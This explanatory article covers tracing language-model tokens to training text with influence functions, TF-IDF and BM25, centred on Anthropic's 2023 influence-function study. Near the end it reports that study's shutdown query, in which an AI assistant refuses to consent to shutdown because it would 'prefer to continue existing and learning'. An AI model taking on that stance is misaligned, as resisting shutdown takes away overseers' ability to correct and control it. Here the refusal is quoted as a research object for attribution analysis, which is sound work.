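# Tracing a language model's next-token choices to training text by retrieval and TF-IDF scoring

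## What it means for training text to influence a token

Training data attribution links a language model's output to particular passages in its training text. Researchers use it to debug models, to clean and audit training data, and to find out where an answer came from. Some methods use the mathematics of training to estimate how much each passage changed the model. Others search the training text for passages that resemble the output, using document-search scores such as TF-IDF, which gives rare shared words more weight than common ones, and BM25, a widely used variant. Search takes far less computation, but whether it finds the same passages depends on what it means for a passage to influence an output, even one as small as a single token.

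### From training text to a probability

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, called the context, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(token | context). For the context "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Rouen" 0.05, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens (these numbers are invented). A program then picks one token and adds it to the context, and the model computes the next set of probabilities.

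In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced thousands of factual completions like this one to training text. The David example comes from their 2025 conference slides, where the top passage retrieved for "Paris" begins, "Jacques-Louis David was a French painter born in Paris on August 30, 1748."

How did such a passage come to matter? The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, and pretraining sets them. Developers gather a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, cut it into training sequences, and run the model over them. For a sequence z made of tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, the loss is

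L(z, θ) = −Σₜ log p(zₜ | z₁ … zₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to each token that in fact came next. After each batch of sequences, an optimiser works out how the loss would respond to a small change in every parameter (this list of responses is the gradient) and moves the parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.

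When training reaches the passage about David, one position has "Jacques-Louis David was a French painter born in" as the context and "Paris" as the next token. The training step makes "Paris" slightly more likely there. Because the model uses the same parameters for every context, the step also changes p(Paris | Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of) and many unrelated predictions. Later steps then change those parameters again. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the influence of a training example ends up distributed across many parameters, with no component of the finished model that identifies the example. Linking a prediction to the example therefore requires reconstructing the connection after training.

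### Three relations that come apart

A training sequence can share words with the context and token, share their meaning, or have raised the token's probability when the model was trained on it. The passage about David plausibly does all three, which is why people confuse these relationships. Three invented sequences show how they differ.

Some training text shares only words with the query, such as "Entrants in the puppy class: Jacques, Louis, David and Paris, all born in March at kennels outside the city of Leeds." A word search would rank this sentence high because it contains nearly every word of the query, including "Paris", but it is about a dog show. If training on it affects our prediction at all, it probably makes it worse, because it trains the model to predict "Leeds" after "the city of".

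A training sentence can state the fact in question but share only words like "the" and "of" with the query, as in "The French capital was the birthplace of the artist who painted the dying Marat." *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) found that training sequences had significant estimated influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. This sentence mentions the city before the painter, which is a reason to expect it to have almost no influence.

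Training text can influence a token without sharing words with the query or stating the relevant fact. Imagine a Russian museum list, printed in Cyrillic, that translates to "Monet, Paris; Manet, Paris; Degas, Paris." It has no written words in common with the English query and contains no statement about David or anyone's birth. Training on it could still make a model slightly more likely to produce "Paris" after a French painter's name, if the model has learned to connect the Russian and English names. Grosse and colleagues found influence between languages, and more of it in larger models.

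One can dispute the second and third verdicts, because it takes an experiment, not just reading, to establish what a sentence does to a particular model. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant experiment on OLMo-3-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, using text from its later fine-tuning instead of its pretraining corpus. They retrieved examples for 1,000 queries in several ways and had another language model grade the top result for relevance from 1 to 5. To test influence, they trained the model for one further step on retrieved examples and measured how much the probability of the target text rose. Retrieval by similarity of the model's internal representations scored 2.83 for relevance and 0.144 for the rise in probability. An older gradient-based method called LoGRA scored lower on relevance, at 2.49, but almost four times as high on the rise, at 0.546, so the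 examples that looked more related raised the probability less. The paper's new method, also called LoRIF, scored higher than both on each measure, which shows that retrieved examples can be both relevant and influential.

### Influence as a question about retraining

Anyone with two texts in hand can check whether they share words or meaning. Influence is different, because it concerns a training run that did not happen. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), the paper by Koh and Liang that brought the idea into deep learning, poses the counterfactual plainly: how would the model's predictions change without this training point? For the running example, with c as the context,

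influence of z = log p(Paris | c; θ) − log p(Paris | c; θ₋z)

where θ₋z are the parameters that the same training procedure would have produced from the corpus with z taken out. A positive value means that z helped.

The definition leaves choices open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that an influence score is ambiguous until one specifies the behaviour measured, the change made to the data, and the process that turns the changed data into a changed model. They tested this on an image classifier small enough for them to compute the effects accurately. The ranking of the training data differed depending on whether they removed an example or gave it extra weight, and on whether they measured an answer's raw score or its loss. Approximation error can't explain these differences, because the methods measured different effects. Matlin, Chakraborty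 and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, conclude that in practice an estimate made for one kind of change to the data does not justify claims about another.

Chance also makes influence harder to measure. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so the same dataset can yield different models, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) stresses. According to *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), the same example may look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. A single retraining is therefore weak evidence of an example's influence, and a careful experimenter averages over many.

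Li, Le and colleagues did this on a small scale. They trained GPT2-small, a model of 124 million parameters, on only 1,024 sequences and measured the effect of removing each of 50 sequences. They used 50 random seeds, each with one run on the full set and 50 runs with a sequence missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs. C4, the web corpus that Chang and colleagues used, has 365 million passages in English. Measuring the effect of every passage with 50 seeds would take about 18 billion runs, each a complete pretraining of a large model, and even one such run is expensive.

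The answer also would not always be the one people want. Suppose that a thousand web pages give David's birthplace. Removing any one of them hardly changes p(Paris | c), because the other 999 remain, but removing them all may greatly reduce it. Each page therefore has an influence near zero, although together they taught the model the fact.

### The influence-function estimate

An influence function replaces retraining with calculus. It takes the finished model and estimates how the parameters would shift if z counted for very slightly more in training, and then how that shift would change the output:

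I(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- f(θ) is the quantity to explain, here log p(Paris | c; θ).
- ∇f(θ) is the query gradient. It has one entry per parameter, giving how fast the log-probability of "Paris" rises as that parameter increases.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the training gradient, the same kind of list for the loss on z. With the minus sign in front, it gives the direction in which training on z pushes the parameters.
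- H is the Hessian, a table of the curvature of the average training loss: how sharply that loss bends as parameters move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
- The raised ᵀ says to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up, once H⁻¹ has rescaled one of them.

Dividing the score by the number of training sequences gives the predicted effect of adding one more copy of z, and reversing the sign gives the predicted effect of removing one.

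A toy model with two parameters shows what the curvature term does. Let the query gradient be (2, 1) and the push from z be (1, −1). Their dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, so z seems to make "Paris" more likely. Now let the curvature be 4 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them. Dividing each term by its curvature gives a score of 2/4 − 1/0.5 = −1.5, so z makes "Paris" less likely. Moving the first parameter would spoil many other predictions, so retraining would mostly undo the helpful part of the push. The second parameter can move more freely, and its movement makes "Paris" less likely.

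H is too large to compute for a real model. For the eight-billion-parameter model of Chang and colleagues, it would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it, for example with EK-FAC. MAGIC, an exact alternative, differentiates backwards through the entire training run and predicts the effect of data changes almost perfectly. But *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the whole run for every prediction to be explained.

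More seriously, the formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but developers of large models stop well before that. Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match the retraining counterfactual poorly in neural networks. They instead interpret their scores as estimates of what happens if one nudges the trained model towards z while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to where they were.

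Li, Le and colleagues compared their scores with the results of the 2,550 real training runs. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects averaged about 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so the scores are informative but noisy. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models with and without all the sentences that carried a given fact or grammatical construction. They confirmed that the models had learned it from those sentences, then checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences high. On average the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the fact or construction itself.

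### Why search comes in

Even if one accepts the estimate's faults, using it requires computing ∇L(z, θ) for every training sequence z, and computing that gradient is most of the work of training on the sequence. Grosse and colleagues estimated that scoring a whole pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining itself, millions of dollars for 2023 models, for each query. The gradients must be recomputed each time because a full gradient is as large as the model, and nobody can store hundreds of millions of them. Chang and colleagues avoided this recomputation by compressing each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which they could save once and reuse. Their index for C4 took up 87 terabytes, and building it still required computing a gradient for every passage.

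Searching a text index takes far less computation than tracing influence with gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) indexes the full training data of an open model, 4.6 trillion tokens, which is nearly thirty times the size of C4. Given a reply of about 450 tokens, the system finds the word sequences that also occur in the training data and retrieves the documents containing them in about four and a half seconds, without a GPU. The search is fast because the index is built in advance and a lookup uses neither gradients nor the model. Because the lookup doesn't use the model, a match doesn't prove influence, and Liu and colleagues warn users against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

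Search can narrow a huge corpus to a few thousand candidates to score with gradients, or it can supply the final list. Both uses depend on influential text sharing words with the output. A search would keep the David passage, which shares words with the output, but would miss the Russian museum list, which doesn't.

Tracing differs from retrieval-augmented generation, the technique chatbots use to look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program fetches documents before the model answers and adds them to the context. The parameters stay the same, but the prediction changes from p(Paris | c) to p(Paris | documents, c). Tracing starts after the model has produced "Paris", searches the corpus that shaped the parameters, and has no effect on the answer. The results also support different claims. Matlin and colleagues distinguish attribution to data that shaped a behaviour from attribution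 to sources that merely support an output. An encyclopedia page that a chatbot looks up today can confirm where David was born even if it went online after training ended, too late to have shaped the parameters.

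## How TF-IDF ranks training sequences for a token

To trace a token, researchers rank training sequences by how well they match the model's own text, the way a search engine ranks documents against a query. In the running example, the query is "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of Paris", which is the context followed by the token being traced. TF-IDF scores each training sequence based on how often a query word occurs in it and how many sequences in the corpus contain that word.

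### Term frequency and inverse document frequency

The first count is the term frequency (TF), the number of times a word appears in a sequence. A sequence that contains "Paris" four times is probably more about Paris than one that contains it once, so it scores higher. TF alone would rank sequences poorly, because most matches would be on words like "the", "in" and "of".

Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, supplied the correction. Her proposal was to judge how specific a word is by its use in the collection instead of by its meaning. A match on a rare word should then count for more than a match on a common one, and Spärck Jones found that this simple change improved results considerably on three test collections. She also found that good performance required the common words, so it is better to give them a low weight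 than to throw them out. The weight later became known as inverse document frequency, or IDF:

IDF(t) = log(N / n)

Here N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word t. The simplest TF-IDF score multiplies TF by IDF for each query word and adds the results.

*Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* (Robertson, 2004) explains why IDF uses a logarithm and why the IDFs of matched words are added. The fraction n/N is the chance that a randomly chosen document contains the word, and IDF is minus the logarithm of that chance. If words occurred independently, the chance of finding two of them in the same document would be the product of their separate chances, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The sum of the IDFs therefore measures how surprising it would be for a random document to contain all the matched words. Words do not occur independently,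 as Robertson admits, and this matters a good deal for names.

### The inverted index

Reading a whole corpus for every query would take too long. An inverted index avoids this by listing, for each word, the documents that contain it. *A first take at building an inverted index*, a section of a 2008 textbook by Manning and colleagues, describes how to build one by collecting the documents, splitting each into tokens, normalising the tokens (so that "Friends" becomes "friend"), and recording where each one occurs.

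To score a query, a program looks up the list for each query word and adds that word's contribution to the running total of every document on the list. It never processes documents that contain none of the words. The length of a word's list is the number of documents containing that word, so the index already provides the document count used in IDF.

*BM25S* (Lù, 2024) moves even more of the computation to the indexing stage. A word's contribution to a document's score doesn't depend on the rest of the query, so Lù's program computes every contribution in advance and adds up the relevant ones when a query arrives. A full table for two million documents and 200,000 words would take 1.6 terabytes of memory, but most contributions are zero because most documents lack most words, and the program stores only the nonzero ones. It handled queries up to 500 times faster than the most popular Python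 implementation of BM25.

### BM25 and its two constants

Plain TF-IDF has two weaknesses. The tenth "Paris" in a document adds as much to the score as the first, and long documents pick up matches just by being long. BM25 corrects for both:

BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / L))

The sum is over the words t in the query Q. Here f is the number of times t occurs in document D, |D| is the length of D, and L is the average document length. Some versions, including Lù's, omit the factor (k₁ + 1). This doesn't change the ranking, because the factor multiplies every score by the same number.

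The constant k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a word stop adding to the score. With k₁ = 1.5 and a document of average length, one occurrence counts as 1 times the word's IDF, two as 1.43, three as 1.67 and ten as 2.17, and no number of occurrences counts for more than 2.5. *Okapi BM25*, another section of the same textbook, explains that at k₁ = 0 only a word's presence matters, while at very large values of k₁ the score uses the raw count.

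The constant b controls the correction for document length, from none at b = 0 to full at b = 1. With b = 0.75, a single occurrence of "Paris" counts for 0.69 times its IDF in a document twice the average length and 1.29 times its IDF in a document half the average length.

Typical settings are k₁ between 1.2 and 2 and b at 0.75, but the best values depend on the documents. Lù compared k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75 with k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, scoring the top ten results out of 100. Switching from the first pair to the second raised the score from 48.1 to 63.8 on FEVER, a fact-checking collection, but lowered it from 49.3 to 40.8 on ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments. By comparison, five published variants of the formula, run with the same constants, averaged between 39.5 and 39.9 across all the collections. A paper that reports a "BM25 baseline" without its constants therefore omits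 a detail that can matter more than the choice of variant.

### The simplified formula of 2023

Grosse and colleagues used what they call a slightly modified BM25 to choose 10,000 candidate sequences per query for their influence calculations. Their formula is

score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × (k₁ + 1) × exists(t, D) / (k₁ + exists(t, D))

IDF(t) = log((C − count(t) + 0.5) / (count(t) + 0.5) + 1)

where exists(t, D) is 1 if the token t appears at least once in D and 0 otherwise, count(t) is the number of documents that contain t, C is the number of documents in the corpus, and k₁ is 1.5.

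Both lines are simpler than they look. When a token is present, the fraction in the first line is (k₁ + 1)/(k₁ + 1), which equals 1 whatever the value of k₁. When the token is absent, the fraction is 0. The constant 1.5 therefore does nothing, and the score is just the sum of the IDFs of the matched tokens, exactly as in ordinary BM25 with k₁ = 0. In the second line, putting the 1 over the same denominator cancels count(t) from the top:

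IDF(t) = log((C + 1) / (count(t) + 0.5))

This is Spärck Jones's ratio with two tiny adjustments.

The added 1 matters for very common words. An older version of IDF lacks it and, as *Okapi BM25* points out, turns negative for any word found in more than half the documents. A word in 900,000 of a million documents would get −2.20, so matching it would lower a document's score. Lucene, the search library whose formula Lù uses by default, also adds the 1.

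The paper defines the sum incorrectly, with t running over the tokens of the document D. Every one of those tokens is in D, so each would contribute its full IDF and the query would not affect the score. Documents with many rare tokens, such as a page of serial numbers, would then rank highest for every query. The formula makes sense only if the sum runs over the query's tokens and counts those found in the document. This reading also fits the paper's description, in which a token's weight increases with the number of times it appears in the query.

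Grosse and colleagues also dropped the correction for length. It would have changed nothing, because all of their training sequences are 512 tokens long.

### A ranking worked by hand

Take an invented corpus of one million documents, and keep six words of the query, leaving out "was", "in", "city" and "of" to shorten the sums. The simplified formula, with natural logarithms, gives these weights:

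| Word | Documents that contain it | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| the | 900,000 | 0.11 |
| born | 50,000 | 3.00 |
| David | 30,000 | 3.51 |
| Paris | 20,000 | 3.91 |
| Louis | 10,000 | 4.61 |
| Jacques | 1,000 | 6.91 |

A short biography of the painter matches all six words and scores 22.0. An auction list with the entry "David, Jacques-Louis. Oil on canvas, unframed" matches only the three words of the name and scores 15.0. A page with the sentence "Edgar Degas was born in Paris, the son of a banker" matches "the", "born" and "Paris" and scores 7.0.

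The biography rightly ranks first. The auction list ranks second, with more than twice the score of the Degas page, even though it contains no birthplaces and doesn't include "Paris", the token we want to explain. This happens because the score is based on the whole query, and here the rare words in the context outweigh the token. "Jacques" alone adds almost as much to the score as all the matching words on the Degas page. "Paris" supplies only 18% of the biography's score, and its share shrinks as the context grows. With a context of 100 different words with an average IDF of 3, it would supply about 1.3% of the maximum score.

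Part of the trouble is that the formula assumes words occur independently. If the three words of the name did, we would expect only 0.3 documents in a million to contain them all. The real number would be much higher, because the words form one man's name, and a page with "Jacques" and "Louis" side by side is quite likely to have "David" next. The formula still gives full credit for each word. If the index instead held "Jacques-Louis David" as a single term, found in 600 documents, its IDF would be 7.4, and the scores would be 14.4 for the biography, 7.4 for the auction list and 7.0 for the Degas page. The order would be the same, but the auction list's lead over the Degas page would shrink to 0.4.

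Full BM25 could make the ranking worse. Suppose the auction list is of average length and has eight lots by David, so that each part of his name occurs eight times. With k₁ = 1.5, the list's score rises to 31.6, well above that of an average-length biography that uses each of the six words once. The simplified formula avoids this by counting only whether each word appears, but it therefore doesn't distinguish a page devoted to David from one that mentions him in passing.

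The example also shows why search programs often skip very common words. The lists for the six words contain 1,011,000 entries in total, and 900,000 of those are for "the". Skipping "the" avoids almost nine-tenths of the reading and changes no score by more than 0.11.

The scoring above counts whole words, but Grosse and colleagues count the model's tokens, which can be parts of words. Suppose the model's vocabulary splits "Jacques" into "Jac" and "ques", which appear in 5,000 and 40,000 documents. Together the two parts score 8.5, more than the whole word, and a page about Jacuzzis and masques might get the full 8.5. Lù has some evidence that such splitting hurts ordinary search. An earlier program that used word parts scored lower than Lù's whole-word version on all seven collections where it ran to completion, for example 75.1 against 80.4 at finding duplicate questions. Lù thinks the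 splitting is the likely reason, though the two programs also differed in other ways. Reducing words to their stems, so that "painted" matches "painting", raised the average slightly, from 38.4 to 39.7.

### Word order, paraphrase and the missing model

The dog-show sentence, in which Jacques, Louis, David and Paris are puppies born at kennels outside Leeds, contains all six words, so it scores 22.0 and ties with the biography. It outranks "Jacques-Louis David was a French painter born in Paris on August 30, 1748", which scores 21.9 because it lacks "the". Shuffling a document's words doesn't change its score, even though the model learned by predicting each word from the ones before it. One remedy is to require an exact match first and use BM25 only to rank the documents that pass, as OLMoTrace does.

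TF-IDF can also make the opposite error, giving a relevant sequence a low score because it uses different words. The sentence about the French capital and the artist who painted the dying Marat states the right fact but scores 0.11, all of it for "the". The Russian museum list scores zero. Sciavolino (2021), in *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, gives the example of "bad guy" and "villain", which mean the same thing but share no words.

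How much this matters depends on the query. Sciavolino compared BM25 with DPR, a neural search system that compares learned representations of meaning, by checking how often one of the top 20 passages contained the answer. On questions that people had typed into Google, DPR succeeded 80.1% of the time and BM25 64.5%. On simple questions about particular people and things, such as "Where was [X] born?", BM25 succeeded 64.4% of the time and DPR 48.2%. DPR had trained only on the Google questions, and extra training on the simple ones raised its score to 82.3%. Still, a rare name is hard to paraphrase, so word matching is more likely to work for a query like ours than the Marat sentence suggests. It is much less likely to work for a token in a joke or a line of general advice.

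TF-IDF's formula doesn't include the language model, which is its most basic limitation. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the task of fact tracing, uses BM25 as a baseline for this reason, to show how well facts can be traced without access to the model. Given the query, anyone with the corpus could compute the ranking before training began. The ranking is the same for a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, a model that gives it 0.05, and a model that never trained on the corpus.

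Robertson does offer a theoretical defence of IDF, but it concerns relevance. Let p be the chance that a relevant document contains a word, and q the chance that an irrelevant one does. If words are independent within each group, the best way to rank documents by their probability of relevance is to give each word the weight

log(p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q))

and add up the weights of the words present. With no information about which documents are relevant, one can set p to one half and estimate q from the whole collection. The weight then becomes log((N − n)/n), which for rare words is almost exactly IDF. Words outside the query get no weight because the theory assumes that they have no connection with relevance. Relevance here means usefulness to a person who asked for something, not influence on a model.

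### What to put in the query

What the scores mean depends on the text the researcher searches for. Akyürek and colleagues pool the words of the model's input and output, which corresponds to searching for the context and the token together. A researcher could also search for either alone. The next table adds a fourth document, a page that mistakenly says Jacques-Louis David was born in Lyon. It contains "the" but not "Paris". The table also includes a new query in which "Lyon" replaces "Paris". "Lyon" appears in 5,000 documents, so its weight is 5.30.

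| Document | Context + "Paris" | Context alone | "Paris" alone | Context + "Lyon" | "Paris" minus "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | 22.0 | 18.1 | 3.9 | 18.1 | +3.9 |
| Mistaken page | 18.1 | 18.1 | 0 | 23.4 | −5.3 |
| Auction list | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Degas page | 7.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.1 | +3.9 |

With the token alone, all 20,000 documents that contain "Paris" tie, including the biography and the Degas page. Full BM25 would break the ties in favour of short pages that repeat the word, such as a list of Paris hotels. With the context alone, the search finds pages about David whatever city they give, so the mistaken page ties with the biography. Question-answering systems have to search this way because they don't yet have the answer. In tracing, we already have the model's output, and adding it to the search breaks the tie. The mistaken page still comes second in the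 combined search, ahead of the auction list, although it contradicts the answer.

The last column isolates the token's contribution to the score by subtracting the "Lyon" score from the "Paris" score. Because each score is a sum, the context terms cancel exactly. A document with only "Paris" gets +3.91, one with only "Lyon" gets −5.30, and one with neither, such as the auction list, correctly gets zero.

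The difference can't rank documents by itself, since the biography and the Degas page get the same value. We first need the context score to pick out documents about David, and can then check which city they contain. The difference also favours the rarer city. The best "Lyon" document scores 23.4 and the best "Paris" document 22.0, so someone who compared only the top scores would conclude that the corpus favours Lyon, because of one mistaken page and a less common word. If the biography also mentioned a museum in Lyon, its difference would fall to −1.39, even though it gives the right birthplace.

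Counting documents avoids the first of these distortions and reduces the second. Suppose that of the 600 documents that name Jacques-Louis David, 420 contain "Paris" and 30 contain "Lyon". Across the whole corpus, 2% of documents contain "Paris" and 0.5% contain "Lyon". "Paris" is 35 times as common in David's documents as in the whole corpus, and "Lyon" is 10 times as common. This favours "Paris", and the rarity of either word no longer skews the comparison. But David also worked in Paris, and counting documents doesn't distinguish those that give his birthplace from those that describe his studio.

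## TF-IDF as a filter before influence functions: the 2023 Anthropic study

A word search can help with tracing even when its ranking is poor, because it can narrow down the training sequences to test with a method that needs more computation. Grosse and colleagues introduced this use of TF-IDF in their 2023 study at the AI company Anthropic. For each query, they kept the 10,000 training sequences with the highest TF-IDF scores and calculated influence only for those. Their language models had up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model in any earlier study of influence functions had 300 million. They mention that Guo and colleagues had already used nearest-neighbour search to pick candidates in 2021. Grosse and colleagues also criticised their own filter, and took most of their published findings from a search that didn't use it.

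### The pipeline

A query in this study has two parts, a prompt and a completion, and the method looks for training sequences that raise log p(completion | prompt). To trace a single token, one makes that token the whole completion. In the running example, the prompt is "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" and the completion is "Paris". The calculation has five steps:

1. Fit EK-FAC, an approximation of the curvature table H, to the model. This is expensive, but one fit serves every query.
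2. Compute the query gradient and multiply it by the inverse of the approximate curvature. Call the result v.
3. Score the training sequences against the query with TF-IDF and keep the top 10,000.
4. Compute the training gradient of each sequence that remains.
5. Multiply v and each training gradient entry by entry, add up the products, reverse the sign, and rank the sequences by the result.

Step 2 needs only one large multiplication. Applying the inverse curvature to every training gradient instead would give the same scores but take 10,000 of them. Step 4 takes most of the computation for a query. With 512 tokens in each sequence, it runs the model forwards and backwards over about 5 million tokens.

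Dropping a relevant document is a worse mistake for the filter than letting in an irrelevant one, because no later step can bring the document back. The Russian museum list would be lost this way. Letting in the dog-show sentence about Jacques, Louis, David and Paris wastes only one gradient computation, and the influence score can still put the sentence near the bottom. A good filter can therefore let in many doubtful documents. In the invented corpus of one million documents, only 600 name Jacques-Louis David, so all of them would fit easily among the 10,000 candidates. The sentence about the painter of the dying Marat would not get in, because it matches only on "the".

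### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) assumes that most of the curvature table's structure is simple, which makes the table small enough to invert.

Grosse and colleagues first replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with the parameters. The true Hessian of a partly trained network can have negative curvature in some directions, which makes the influence formula hard to interpret. The Gauss-Newton Hessian has no negative curvature, and adding a small constant to every curvature value (damping) guarantees that an inverse exists. With this approximation, however, the method can't represent learning in which several parts of the network have to change together.

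Grosse and colleagues also compute influence through only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) parameters, holding the rest fixed. In each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, the attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP processes each token's information separately. Their reasons for using only the MLPs are that these contain most of the parameters and that earlier research had located factual knowledge there, but they expect to have missed some influence that passes through the other parameters.

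EK-FAC then assumes that the layers don't interact, so each layer has its own block of the curvature table. Within a layer, the gradient for one weight is the activity at its input multiplied by an error signal at its output. The method also assumes that activities and error signals vary independently, so it can build the whole block from two small tables, one showing how the input activities vary together and one showing how the error signals do. For example, a layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs (invented sizes) has 64 million weights. Its full block would have about 4 quadrillion entries, compared with 272 million in the two small tables combined.

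The procedure so far is an older method called K-FAC. The two tables define a set of directions in which the layer's weights can move. EK-FAC corrects K-FAC by keeping these directions but measuring the curvature along each one directly, which takes another 64 million numbers in the example. For the 52-billion-parameter model, even this used too much memory, so the researchers split the small tables into blocks as well.

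Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on a model of 810 million parameters by comparing its estimates with the effect of actually nudging the trained model towards a sequence, which is what they take influence functions to estimate. EK-FAC matched this effect about as well as LiSSA, an older method that must repeat a long calculation for every query. Both did better than a plain product of the two gradients with no curvature term. The top sequences from the plain product had no noticeable connection with the query, while those from EK-FAC clearly shared words with it. EK-FAC's extra correction may matter less than the rest of the method, since Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from it in their small models and used K-FAC, which lacks it.

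### The filter's bias and the search without it

Grosse and colleagues wrote that the filtering step "significantly biases the results", for two reasons. When two queries produce different lists of influential sequences, readers can't tell from the lists whether the model learned the two answers from different kinds of text or the word search supplied different candidates. The filter also hides the cases that interested the researchers most, in which a model generalises from a text to a query that shares its theme but few of its words.

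Their alternative, query batching, works because a training gradient doesn't depend on the query. A program can compute the gradient of a sequence once, score it against many queries and throw it away. It must hold the vector v for every query in memory, and each v has as many entries as the model has MLP parameters. Saving the training gradients to disk would not help, because loading one takes longer than computing it again.

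The researchers therefore compressed v. For each layer, v is a grid of numbers with one entry per weight, and they replaced it with a rank-32 approximation, a sum of 32 simple grids that each need only one number per row and one per column. For the layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs, this reduces 64 million numbers to 640,000. Such compression can be expected to work because, before the curvature step, a query's gradient is exactly a sum of simple grids, one for each token, so a short query's gradient has low rank. This no longer holds after the curvature step, but in tests on the 52-billion-parameter model the compressed vectors gave almost the same influence scores as the full ones. With compression, hundreds of queries fit in memory together.

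Grosse and colleagues estimated how many random sequences an unfiltered search would have to scan to find ten as influential as the ten most influential TF-IDF candidates. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million.

That estimate is also the study's best evidence in favour of TF-IDF. Searching 10,000 sequences chosen by word overlap was about as effective for finding high influence scores as searching 5 million chosen at random, so influential text is far more common among word matches than elsewhere. The two searches may still find different text.

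Batching takes more compute than the filter unless many queries share the scan. If 100 queries share a scan of 10 million sequences, that is 100,000 gradients per query, ten times what the filter needs. Any query added later requires a new scan. The 10 million sequences, about 5 billion tokens, were only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so the researchers thought they had probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they found. Training gradients still took by far the most compute.

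### One query in both searches

In the study's best-known query, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the study calculated influence using smaller models that had only been pretrained. The results therefore concern which texts made such an answer possible before fine-tuning, and don't explain why the fine-tuned assistant gave it.

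For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence in the unfiltered search was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man in a desert, close to death from thirst, watching a snake. Among the TF-IDF candidates, the most influential was an account of a day with chronic illness, written as an argument between the sufferer's Body, Brain, Bowels and Depression.

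The illness passage got through the word filter because it shares words with the query. It contains "living", and its characters tell each other to "shut up" and try to "lay back down", so "shut" and "down" match too, though in quite different senses. A long passage can match on incidental words like these and then get a high influence score for its theme. The filter therefore keeps a passage with an abstract connection to the query only if their words also happen to match.

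The 810-million-parameter model gave very different results. Its top sequences included a history of Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had "grown accustomed to existing" without a bishop nearby, and a news article about an Israeli coalition with "no right to continue existing".

The study's other findings also depend on which sequences the researchers scored:

| Finding | Sequences scored |
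|---|---|
| No clear copying in ordinary assistant answers | Mainly TF-IDF candidates |
| Exact matches for famous quotations | Unfiltered scan |
| How concentrated influence is | Unfiltered scan of about 5 million sequences |
| More abstract influence in larger models | Mostly unfiltered scans |
| Effect of word order | Top sequences from both searches, then sequences written for the test |

The researchers looked for copying among TF-IDF candidates because the filter favors sequences that share words with the query, and a copied passage shares most of its words with the original, even after considerable rewording. They found no clear case of an ordinary answer that copied a whole sentence or followed the flow of ideas in a paragraph. To check that their method could detect copying, they used six famous passages as queries. For all six, the top sequences in the unfiltered scan contained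 the passage.

### How concentrated influence is

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that an answer comes from somewhere between a handful of training sequences and millions of them. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a very crude measure because it ignores sequences with negative influence, and they suspect that it understates the concentration.

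The highest scores follow a power law, meaning that they become rarer at a steady rate as they increase, and extreme scores are more common than in a bell curve. The paper gives an exponent of 2.28 for the shutdown query. Under its printed formula, sequences with twice the influence would be about a fifth as common. But the paper also reports an infinite standard deviation, which is true only if the exponent in the formula is one lower. Sequences with twice the influence would then be about 0.4 times as common.

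Even the top scores are small. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole completion by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 means an increase of about 10%. For the eight queries the researchers plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1. A typical completion contains much more information than any one of these sequences accounted for, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned it from a great many sequences together. The top match for the opening of *Anna Karenina* contained the full sentence but scored only 0.009, perhaps because one more copy of a famous quotation adds little when the corpus already has so many.

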